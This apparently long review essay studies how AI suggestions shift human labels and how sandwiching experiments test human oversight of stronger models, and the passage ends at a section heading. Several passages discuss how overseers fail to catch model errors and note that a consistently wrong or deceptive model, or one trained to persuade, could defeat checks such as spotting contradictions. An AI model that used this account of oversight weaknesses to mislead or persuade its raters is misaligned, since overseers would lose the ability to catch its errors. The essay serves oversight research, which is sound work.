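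The control group labeled only 4 of the 200 excerpts as describing someone who based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives. The group with the plain list labeled 19 that way, and the motive tied for second place. A health department planning its next campaign from the assisted labels might invest in publishing statistics, even though unassisted readers found that hardly any of these speakers had mentioned them.

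### Whether experts resist better

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, but an earlier and much smaller study suggests that expertise does not reliably protect against influence. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four international policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript alone and another that already had GPT-4's labels, and a different expert labeled each transcript in each setting. The experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Excluding one expert whose session was interrupted, they also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96.

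Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference, but they calculated it over paragraphs labelled by only four experts, whose reactions varied widely. One expert's agreement with the model rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, while another's rose from 59.6% to 62.2%, although the second expert worked almost four times as fast with suggestions. A test that counts each expert once gives a p-value of about 0.09. All four moved towards the model, but four is too few to estimate how far experts in general would move. Both experiments also used older models, but more recent results from Shi and colleagues, whose raters followed newer models' wrong answers, suggest that the tendency persists.

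### Measuring the shift

This comparison needs groups that differ only in whether they saw AI suggestions. If annotators choose whether to use the assistant, enthusiasts will end up in one group and skeptics in the other. Attitudes toward AI can affect labels even on tasks with right answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI readings of emission tables, and the half who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. Randomly assigning people to conditions balances these attitudes on average, and giving both groups the same items rules out differences in the material.

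The next step is to compare whole distributions, not just the winning label. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and let pₖ be the share of unassisted annotators who choose answer k and qₖ the share of assisted ones. A simple measure of the distance between the groups is

shift = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

If unassisted annotators split 40/35/25 and assisted ones 70/20/10, at least ½ × (30 + 15 + 15) = 30% of the labels would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The most common answer is the same in both groups, so a dataset that keeps only that answer would show no effect.

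Using the same shares, the chance that two randomly chosen annotators differ is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share choosing option k. It falls from about 66% without suggestions to 46% with them. When every annotator has seen the same suggestion, some of their agreement comes from the suggestion, so higher agreement is weaker evidence of reliable labels than researchers usually take it to be. Losing disagreement matters most when the disagreement is itself informative. For example, if a third of readers find a joke offensive but the assisted labels unanimously call it inoffensive, a model trained on those labels will not learn that some readers are offended.

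Suggestions can also change people's labels without changing how often they disagree. If 70% of people without suggestions call a post hateful and 30% of people with suggestions do, two random annotators from the same group differ 42% of the time in either group, despite the 40-point shift. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a project on hate speech in text and images, used agreement to check whether a model's hints had influenced its annotators. After working with the hints, the annotators labeled 500 new items without them. Agreement was nearly the same (a kappa of 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them), and the team concluded that the hints had a negligible influence. But similar agreement does not rule out a shift, and because the two sets contained different items, nobody could tell whether the hints had changed any label. The earlier work with hints may also have shaped how the annotators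 labeled without them.

The reference group must also be free of AI influence. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked abnormal events such as crimes and accidents. Each person labeled five videos from scratch and five with segments that a model had proposed. Assisted annotators agreed with one another more (0.67 against 0.62 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance), and both groups matched a consensus about equally well (0.64 and 0.63). The researchers took the second result as evidence that the suggestions had not distorted anyone's judgment. But six people labeled each video, three of them with suggestions, and the consensus drew on all six. If the three assisted annotators accept the same mistaken boundary and the other three disagree about where it belongs,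 the consensus will include the mistake. The researchers could have avoided this by scoring everyone against only the unassisted annotators, excluding each person's own labels from their reference group.

Small groups also differ by chance. On a yes/no question where people are evenly split, two independent groups of five will differ by about 25 percentage points on average, even with no AI involved. Analysts can allow for this by randomly shuffling the annotators between the groups many times, recalculating the shift each time, and checking whether the observed shift is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. As with spot checks, detecting small effects requires large samples, and pooling over many items helps.

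### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Developers often use human labels to score the model that supplied the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same models against labels made with and without AI suggestions. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model finds. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against unassisted majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

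A little algebra shows why. Let

- q be the share of the model's labels that people would also give without suggestions,
- s be the share of the remaining labels that people accept once they see them.

If people keep the labels they already agreed with, the measured agreement is

q + (1 − q) × s.

With s = 0.7, a model that people agree with 40% of the time scores 82%, and one that they agree with 80% of the time scores 94%. The weaker model gains more, so the 40-point gap between them shrinks to 12. Two themes in the New York data fit this pattern. On trust in community organizations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. On hopes for life after the pandemic, where it already matched the unassisted majority fairly well, its F1 stayed at 0.81.

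The influenced labels can also distort comparisons with other models. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but 0.44 against people's, and the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human annotators. Labels that have moved towards GPT-4's will therefore probably also favor models that label similarly, and a model closer to unassisted opinion may score lower.

In the extreme case, a model does all the labeling. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) used Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model to judge how relevant a search result is. Reordering the results of existing search systems by Umbrela's judgments improved the systems, according to human judges. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, its scores were far higher than human judgments supported, and its ranking of the systems no longer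 matched the human ranking well. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, fell to 0.63. A developer who saw only Umbrela's scores could not have told how much of the gain was real.

Human review of a model's labels falls between this case and a fully independent test. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds that the damage can spread, because developers also use reviewed labels to train or calibrate AI judges, whose errors then compound. The obvious remedy is to keep a test set that people label without seeing AI suggestions. This is expensive, but only the test data needs it, and developers can still use assisted labels elsewhere if they accept that the suggestions shift them.

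### Two explanations for a shift

None of this proves that the assisted labels are worse. An annotator who has to keep track of 20 themes may overlook one, and a suggestion can point out something the annotator would agree with. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labeling what a text reveals about its speaker, people judged first and then saw the model's answer. Annotators had overlooked an Italian remark that some food did not look vegetarian, which the model correctly identified as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. Workers in the New York experiment rated their suggestions between somewhat helpful and helpful overall. Unassisted agreement there was only low to medium, so the control group's labels contained plenty of noise that suggestions could remove.

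The other explanation is that the suggestion replaced the annotator's own reading. Schroeder and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may interpret a theme differently from people. Its F1 on health education was 0.20 against the unassisted majority and 0.76 against the assisted one, which may mean that annotators had adopted GPT-4's interpretation of that theme. Something similar happened in Choi and colleagues' study when experts drew up topic lists before labeling. The two who had GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and ended with 12, while the two who worked from scratch ended with 27. The final list that all four agreed on included policing and surveillance, which GPT-4 had missed and the experts firmly defended in discussion.

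Some annotators may have no opinion for an AI suggestion to replace. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. In two datasets of human feedback on AI outputs, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. When annotators have no settled opinion, their unassisted labels are a poor guide to intent, and a shift away from those labels may neither correct a mistake nor move them away from what they really think.

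Asking people whether they agree with their assisted label is unlikely to show whether it reflects their own opinion. Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the option they rejected, and will even defend that option. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the same failure among people labeling preferences for AI training. Someone who approves a label a minute after accepting it may be doing so only because it is on the screen.

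### Follow-ups that would separate the explanations

A delayed judgment can test whether the suggestions have a lasting effect. Some weeks later, the assisted group and the control group both label the same excerpts again without suggestions. The changes in the control group's labels show the effect of time alone. If the assisted group's labels return to the control group's distribution, the suggestions replaced people's views only while people could see them.

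If the labels don't return to what they were without suggestions, the result is harder to interpret, because the AI's influence can last without being an improvement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified medical samples with advice from an AI that made systematic errors, and they went on making the same errors after the advice stopped. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants, in which interacting with a biased AI increased the bias in people's own judgments more than interacting with other people did. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested opinions directly, in two preregistered experiments where 2,582 people wrote about social questions with an assistant that suggested slanted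 text. Their answers to a survey after the task moved towards the assistant's position, so the influence reached beyond the text they wrote, but the survey doesn't show whether they would still have held those views a month later.

Counter-suggestions address a question that a delay leaves open, which is whether people agree with the model's tags or accept any tags they are shown. A third group would see tags that the model had not suggested, chosen so that unassisted annotators apply them about as often as the model's own. Suppose that rate is 40%, and it rises to 80% when people see the model's tags. If the rate for the substitute tags also rises to 80%, people are accepting whatever appears on the screen. If it rises only to 50%, most of the effect depends on the model's particular suggestions, which fits the idea that people considered the tags and agreed with them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*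 (2025) proposes a related check for relevance labels, in which evaluators randomly flip some of the AI's labels and count how many the human reviewers catch. Matters of opinion have no errors to catch, so a flipped label works as a counter-suggestion, and its uptake has to be compared with the unassisted rate.

Neither Schroeder and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested a delayed judgment or a counter-suggestion, and no published study of subjective labeling appears to have combined the two. The closest design is Vicente and Matute's, which *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reused. In the later study's first experiment, participants saw ten samples with wrong AI advice, then five of the same type without advice. The error rate on those five measured how much of the AI's bias they had absorbed. To adapt this design to opinions, researchers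 would replace the error rate with the distance from the unassisted group. The New York experiment would need an added condition with counter-suggestions and a second session in which everyone labels without AI suggestions.

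## Testing assisted non-experts against experts

When a question has a right answer that somebody knows, an evaluator can sort the changes caused by AI help into corrections and drift. In sandwiching, experts provide that knowledge. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists, and the method is named for this position between the two groups. The ordinary people do the task with the AI's help, and the specialists judge the results.

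### Three parties and one rule

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran the first experiment on it the following year. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe what each party brings:

- The experts have all the knowledge and skill that the task requires and make an honest effort to judge it well.
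- The model has most of the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it when someone simply asks.
- The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill to do it or to judge it.

The non-experts may question the model, retrain it or use it in any other way. They may not get help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end of each round.

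One of Cotra's examples was medical advice from GPT-3. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts from social media. The challenge is for people without medical training to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They might keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence, although Bowman and colleagues doubted that this would always work.

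The non-experts may not consult experts while they work, which puts them in the position everybody would be in with an AI that outperforms all specialists. If they could ask a doctor, their success would be no evidence that the technique works on tasks that have no experts. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and the experts then compare the result with what careful expert supervision achieves. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the technique and start again. They hope to find a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because people overseeing a more capable system would have no experts to tell them when it failed.

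The test uses the experts' verdict as a stand-in for the user's intent, so a change that the model's help makes to a non-expert's judgment counts as a correction if it moves toward that verdict and as drift if it moves away. The model must perform better than the non-experts and worse than the experts. If the non-experts already matched the experts, help could only leave their judgments unchanged or make them worse, and a spot check would be enough. If the model already matched the experts, anyone who copied it would get a perfect score, and the results wouldn't distinguish careful oversight from blind trust.

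### Exam questions and short stories

The 2022 experiment simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using published answer keys instead of live experts.

One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes for each question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. The data-labeling company Surge AI hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of Anthropic's chat assistant, then 100 different ones alone.

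| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best model-only method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt that a reward model scored highest. A vote combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident participants. People using the model beat both people alone and the model alone by wide margins, and they closed 55% of the gap between people alone and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

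These are net figures. On MMLU, help produced about 18 more corrections than cases of drift per 100 judgments, but the participants answered different questions with and without help, so no one can count the two separately. The confidence ratings point to some errors that nobody doubted. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote of the four participants reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

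Bowman and colleagues didn't think the result justified using the method to oversee more capable systems. They had excluded one person from each group who scored too high alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) to count as a non-expert, and they acknowledged that this made it harder to notice cases where the model's help didn't improve accuracy. They had also shown participants the right answer after each question, which a real overseer never sees, to encourage them to try different ways of questioning the model. This feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

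### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants reported that they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic, asked it about each answer choice separately, and reset the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. For questions about the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. The result looked like evidence that people can question an unreliable model and work out when it's wrong.

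Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who had sent more than one message were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew themselves and otherwise accepting the model's answer. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference, so people may have used a different strategy there.

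Conversation length is indirect evidence. People probably ask more about hard questions, and they would then do worse after long conversations however well they asked. But a rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose people know a share k of the MMLU answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone was 57.2%, so

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572,

which gives k ≈ 0.43. If they copy the model on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, they will score

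0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

The measured figure was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably does worse on questions people can't answer. Still, the strategy could account for much of the gain without anyone noticing a model error.

This kind of gain shrinks as models improve. If people still knew 43% of the answers, a model that scored 95% would raise the combined score to only about 97%. The strategy also doesn't prevent over-reliance, which is accepting the assistant's wrong conclusion when the person would have done better alone. A person who copies the model on every unfamiliar question adopts all of its errors on those questions.

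### Talking to a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would matter little. They took questions on three subjects that few people know (contract law, evidence law and surgery) from published study materials and cut each question down to one right and one wrong answer. For a fourth subject, the grammar of the artificial language Lojban, they made pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got exactly 75% of the questions in each field right. The 192 participants, hired online, each answered one question from every field, three that the model got right and one that it got wrong. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, chatted with the model for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes), and then estimated the probabilities again. Their instructions included the methods that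 had seemed to work in 2022, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model.

In this setting, an evaluator sees a real system's own best answer, which is usually right, so always agreeing scores well. Anyone who had agreed with GPT-3.5 on every question would have scored 75%. Earlier experiments on AI advice often had the AI argue for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%.

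The participants were right on 55% of the questions alone and on 71% after talking to the model. Their 71% was significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). They gave 768 answers, and the researchers counted 72 conversations that ended with the right answer although the model had been wrong beforehand. The other figures in the table are calculated from the rounded total of 71%.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
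|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | about 473 | about 103 | 576 |
| Model wrong | 72 | 120 | 192 |
| Total | about 545 | about 223 | 768 |

People rejected about 103 of the model's right answers and avoided 72 of its wrong ones. If they would have scored 55% without help on both kinds of question, the model's help raised their accuracy to 82% where it was right and lowered it to 38% where it was wrong. That would mean at least 156 corrections and at least 34 cases of drift, with a net gain of about 16 points overall but a loss of 18 points on the questions where oversight matters most. Assuming the same starting accuracy for both may overstate the loss, since people may also find the questions the model gets wrong harder.

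Belief in the model's answer rose by an average of 1.51 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a person gives an answer) when the model was right, and by 0.80 when it was wrong. A person who started at 50% would end at 82% and 69%, respectively. Some of the rise is reasonable, because the instructions said that the model was right most of the time. Somebody who knows nothing about Lojban therefore has good reason to put more than 50% on any answer it gives, including the wrong ones. The smaller rise on wrong answers suggests that people also picked up some signs of error.

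The researchers read the 72 conversations that ended with the right answer despite the model's initial error. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer when the participant asked. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one broke the rules by asking an outside source, one already knew the answer and six learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. So participants corrected about 21% of the model's 192 wrong answers through the kind of questioning that sandwiching experiments are meant to find. Recchia and colleagues warn that this success might not last, because looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

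#### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants first read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. Thinking about why they might be wrong makes people less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe, and the researchers hoped the arguments would have the same effect. The arguments did make people more cautious. Belief in the model's answer rose by 1.07 in log-odds in this group, compared with 1.60 in the other. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned analysis.

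On the questions that the model got wrong, however, the group with both arguments did clearly better (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it bears most directly on drift. The same group's stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well. When a model is right three times out of four, confident agreement with it makes people's stated probabilities look good, while hesitation makes them look worse on the many questions the model got right.

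Half the participants could also earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their methods improved by at least 10 percentage points. The offer had no measurable effect on their answers, and nobody earned the bonus. The best attempt raised GPT-3.5 from 75% to 84.9%. That participant's long conversations in effect gave the model more reasoning steps, so the improvement may have come more from those steps than from any skill at spotting errors.

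### Twenty minutes of research for each answer

The participants in the first study had little time and no way to look anything up, and they may not have cared much. A second study gave its participants better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a smaller version of the task and paid them at least $840 each for 48 questions in the same four fields. For each question, participants

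1. read the question and stated a probability for each answer,
2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and stated the probabilities again,
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and stated their final probabilities.

Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one item, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in one verb, and GPT-4 suggested looking up what each verb meant. Subject experts confirmed that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one of its suggested questions seemed likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth.

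The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right on 73% of the questions, and people who saw only GPT-4's answer were right on 74% (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 people to finish, accuracy was 72% with the suggestions and 74% without. The remaining 39 worked under revised instructions and earned an extra $15 for each right answer, and their accuracy was 75% with the suggestions and 74% without.

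The failure is more worrying because the list made people more doubtful of GPT-4's correct answers but not of its wrong ones. Where GPT-4 was wrong, the probabilities given by both groups moved towards its answer by the same amount. Where it was right, the group with the suggestions moved less. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the list may have divided people's attention. The questions themselves may also have been weak, since the experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead anywhere useful. The study can't separate these explanations. Comparing several forms of help in one experiment, as DeepMind researchers did with nine versions of a fact-checking assistant, is better suited to that.

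Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. This rise is harder to justify than the one in the first study. Reading that a usually reliable system prefers an answer is a reason to believe it, but 20 minutes of looking for the truth should on average weaken belief in a false answer. Confidence rose even among people who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. If an answer rests on ten claims and nine are true, someone who checks five at random has an even chance of finding all five correct and concluding that the answer is right.

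Ten further people did the same task with web searches alone and averaged 73%. The group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but GPT-4's advice may have made no difference to average accuracy. The spread of scores did differ. Two people in this group scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of those who had seen its answers clustered near 75%, GPT-4's own score. The advice may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones by pulling everyone towards the same answers. Comparing only averages would miss such an effect.

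The researchers trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on records of the two best people's searches to try to teach it their methods. On 362 new questions, it did no better than when asked directly.

### The model alone as a baseline

In the 2022 experiment, people using the model did better than the model alone, but in both of these studies they did not. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite, suggests that this is common, since people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and generally did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. Sandwiching always involves the second situation, because the model has to be better than the non-experts.

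For that reason, Recchia and colleagues want researchers to compare any oversight method with simply showing people the model's answer. As of 2025, they knew of no published test in which people using a more elaborate method had beaten that baseline with an up-to-date model. Even their own baseline was an easy one, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not been trained to make their answers persuasive, whereas a model trained on human approval learns what convinces people.

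Both models are now old, but the problem persists with newer ones. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 experiment, raters who saw Claude Sonnet 4.6's suggestions were also right less often than the model alone.

To measure drift with sandwiching, the evaluator has to report accuracy separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. Overall accuracy favors people who agree with the model, and increasingly so as the model improves. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who always agrees scores 95%. Someone who rejects half of its errors but also 5% of its right answers is a better safeguard against drift, yet scores less than 93%.

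### Weaker models in place of the non-experts

Experiments like these take a lot of people's time. At 20 minutes a question, the 106 participants in the second study did about 1,700 hours of research to test one form of help. To shorten such experiments from weeks to hours, researchers often have a weaker language model play the non-expert, a method they call artificial sandwiching. The weaker model gets help from a stronger one, and an answer key serves as the expert.

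If a weaker model stands in for the non-expert and differs from the stronger model only in ability, it should always copy the stronger model, and researchers learn nothing about oversight. Researchers therefore add a conflict, for example by having two copies of the strong model debate a question, with one defending the wrong answer. But the researchers choose how this assistant is unreliable, and a real assistant may mislead people in ways they didn't think of.

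One result from the weak models used as stand-ins for people did carry over. Recchia and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared weak models that heard only the strong model's preferred answer with weak models that heard arguments for both sides. Overall accuracy showed no consistent difference, but hearing both sides helped when the strong model's preferred answer was wrong. The first study found the same pattern in people. Hearing both sides also made the weak models less accurate when the strong model was right, but it did not have that effect on people.

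The problem with the MMLU data can also arise when models judge debates between other models, as in an experiment by Engels and colleagues (2025). More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may have known more of the answers, which would make the result less encouraging for oversight.

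Artificial sandwiching is useful for trying out many methods before testing the best ones on people. It can't measure drift in human judgments, because the weak model may not react to persuasive text as a person would. Language models also show confirmation bias, but not necessarily to the same degree as people.

### Experts who each know part of the answer

Sandwiching lacks qualified experts when a task spans more fields than one person can master. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on the fact that specialists can often rule out an answer even when they can't identify the right one. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart.

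Their method applies to questions with K ≥ 3 possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in that person's field is right. A yes identifies the right answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

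Let A be the accuracy of the system under test and q the share of questions on which its answer avoids the excluded option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the excluded option is one of K − 1 wrong ones. So

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Suppose each question has four possible answers and the system avoids the excluded one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The uncorrected 90% is misleadingly high because even a system that is always wrong would avoid the excluded answer two times out of three.

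An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n exclusions to be as precise as n full answers, which is almost four times as many in this example. The yes answers make up part of the difference. Of 1,000 questions with four options, about 250 will happen to reach the right specialist and get a yes, which is a full answer. The other 750 will get exclusions, which are worth about 194 full answers, for a total of about 444. That is less than half of the 1,000 that an all-knowing expert would provide if one existed.

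Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on language models with standard benchmarks, including financial and medical questions, and found that it tracked accuracy without an answer key. They also improved systems of AI agents automatically, using the estimate as a score.

Although the formula was used to evaluate AI systems, it needs only one answer per question, so it works just as well for people with AI help. An evaluator could estimate the same non-experts' accuracy with and without help, then subtract the unassisted accuracy from the assisted accuracy to get corrections minus drift. The method is much weaker on individual judgments. If help turns a right answer into a wrong one on a four-option question, there is only a one-in-three chance that the specialist excluded that wrong answer.

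The estimate also depends on specialists excluding only wrong answers. If 2% of the exclusions in the example remove the right answer, the estimate falls from 70% to about 66%. Specialists are most likely to make such mistakes on problems that cut across fields, such as a heart complaint caused by a drug taken for another condition, and these are the problems the method is meant for. The method is also of little use for essays or plans, which don't come as a list of options divided by field.

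### When the expert is the wrong judge

The discussion so far treats the expert's verdict as the user's intent. This is usually fair on questions of fact, since a person who asks which Lojban sentence is correct wants the correct one. Bowman and colleagues make the same assumption when they describe experts as people who make a good-faith effort to oversee the task.

For many requests, though, an expert can answer only part of the question. A doctor can say whether a treatment is likely to prolong a patient's life by two months, but the patient has to decide whether that is worth the side effects. Suppose patients rate an AI system's advice on such choices, a second AI points out considerations, and doctors provide the final check. If the doctors tend to favor treatment, a patient who prefers to stop will count as mistaken. An assistant that talks that patient into continuing will then appear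 to have corrected an error, when it has caused drift. In such cases, sandwiching can make a harmful effect look like an improvement, and sampling more doctors would only make the wrong result seem more certain.

AI can sway experts too. The policy specialists in Choi and colleagues' study moved towards GPT-4's labels when they saw them, so experts who provide the reference have to reach their verdicts before seeing the AI's.

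Using people with more time or context as the reference, instead of experts, gets closer to the user's intent. The QuALITY experiment compared people who had five minutes with people who had as long as they needed. The extra time taught the second group only about the story, which fits the definition of intent as what a person would say with enough time and information. The essay *automation collapse* mentions a general version, in which people with extra context make some of the judgments and researchers check whether training on feedback from people without that context gives the same results. For a novel written to a reader's taste, the reference would be readers with similar taste who have read all of it, as in OpenAI's book project. This costs far more than asking a literary scholar, but the scholar's taste might differ from the reader's.

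Extra time helps only if a person could eventually reach the answer. If a system outperforms all experts, even in their own fields, neither specialists nor users with more time can supply a reference answer. Evaluators can still use tasks whose answers they already know, such as finding a flaw that someone planted in the output. Or they can rely on a method that passed while experts were still ahead and hope that it continues to work. Bowman and colleagues intended this second use, but it has the same weakness as checking only easy cases, because the tasks experts could judge may not resemble the ones they can't. For example, a method that relies on catching contradictions could pass every test on today's models and fail on a later model that doesn't contradict itself.

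Recchia and colleagues raise a further difficulty for the judgment that may matter most: whether a powerful AI is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. Evaluators already know what the AI will say and that it is usually right about other things, and they may also work for a company that hopes the claim is true. This can incline them to believe the AI before any assistant has helped them, so even their unassisted evaluation would not be independent.

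## A fact-checking assistant shown to raters in nine versions

A sandwiching experiment that tests only one form of help can't show which part of the help leads people to follow wrong answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking assistant, showed it to raters in nine versions, from a bare list of searches to a full argument with a verdict, and compared each group with people who worked alone. Google DeepMind's safety agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the worry behind this design, that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI and so add nothing.

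Raters judged whether individual sentences were accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from real answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became its gold label, which the study treated as correct. The raters under test were crowdworkers who could search the web. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

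### How the assistant checks a sentence

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written. It works through a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. The claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C becomes two: strawberries contain the vitamin, and the amount is a significant part of what a person needs in a day.
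2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the results as evidence. A program checks that each quotation matches the source word for word.
4. It explains, citing the evidence, whether each claim holds. For the strawberries, it compares 58.8 milligrams of vitamin C in 100 grams of fruit with an adult's daily need of 40 milligrams.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

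To get a confidence score, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and dropped the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence is about 0.61. With two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 0.5. The confidence scores matched the AI's accuracy fairly well, but they measure only how consistent the model is, so a model that makes the same mistake in every run gets a confidence of 1.

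### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised that to 80.6%. The AI scored 87.7%. It was worse than people, however, on the sentences where its own runs disagreed. The researchers therefore used confidence-based routing, in which the AI's rating stands when its confidence is above a threshold and people rate everything else. A threshold of 0.62 left 280 sentences for people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so routing gained

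(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 points,

which raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The researchers chose the threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

Routing leaves many errors unreviewed. Based on the rounded figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people rated. The other 125 or so were on sentences where the model's answers agreed with each other. People did not rate those sentences, so giving raters better help cannot correct the errors in them.

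### Comparing assisted raters with people who work alone

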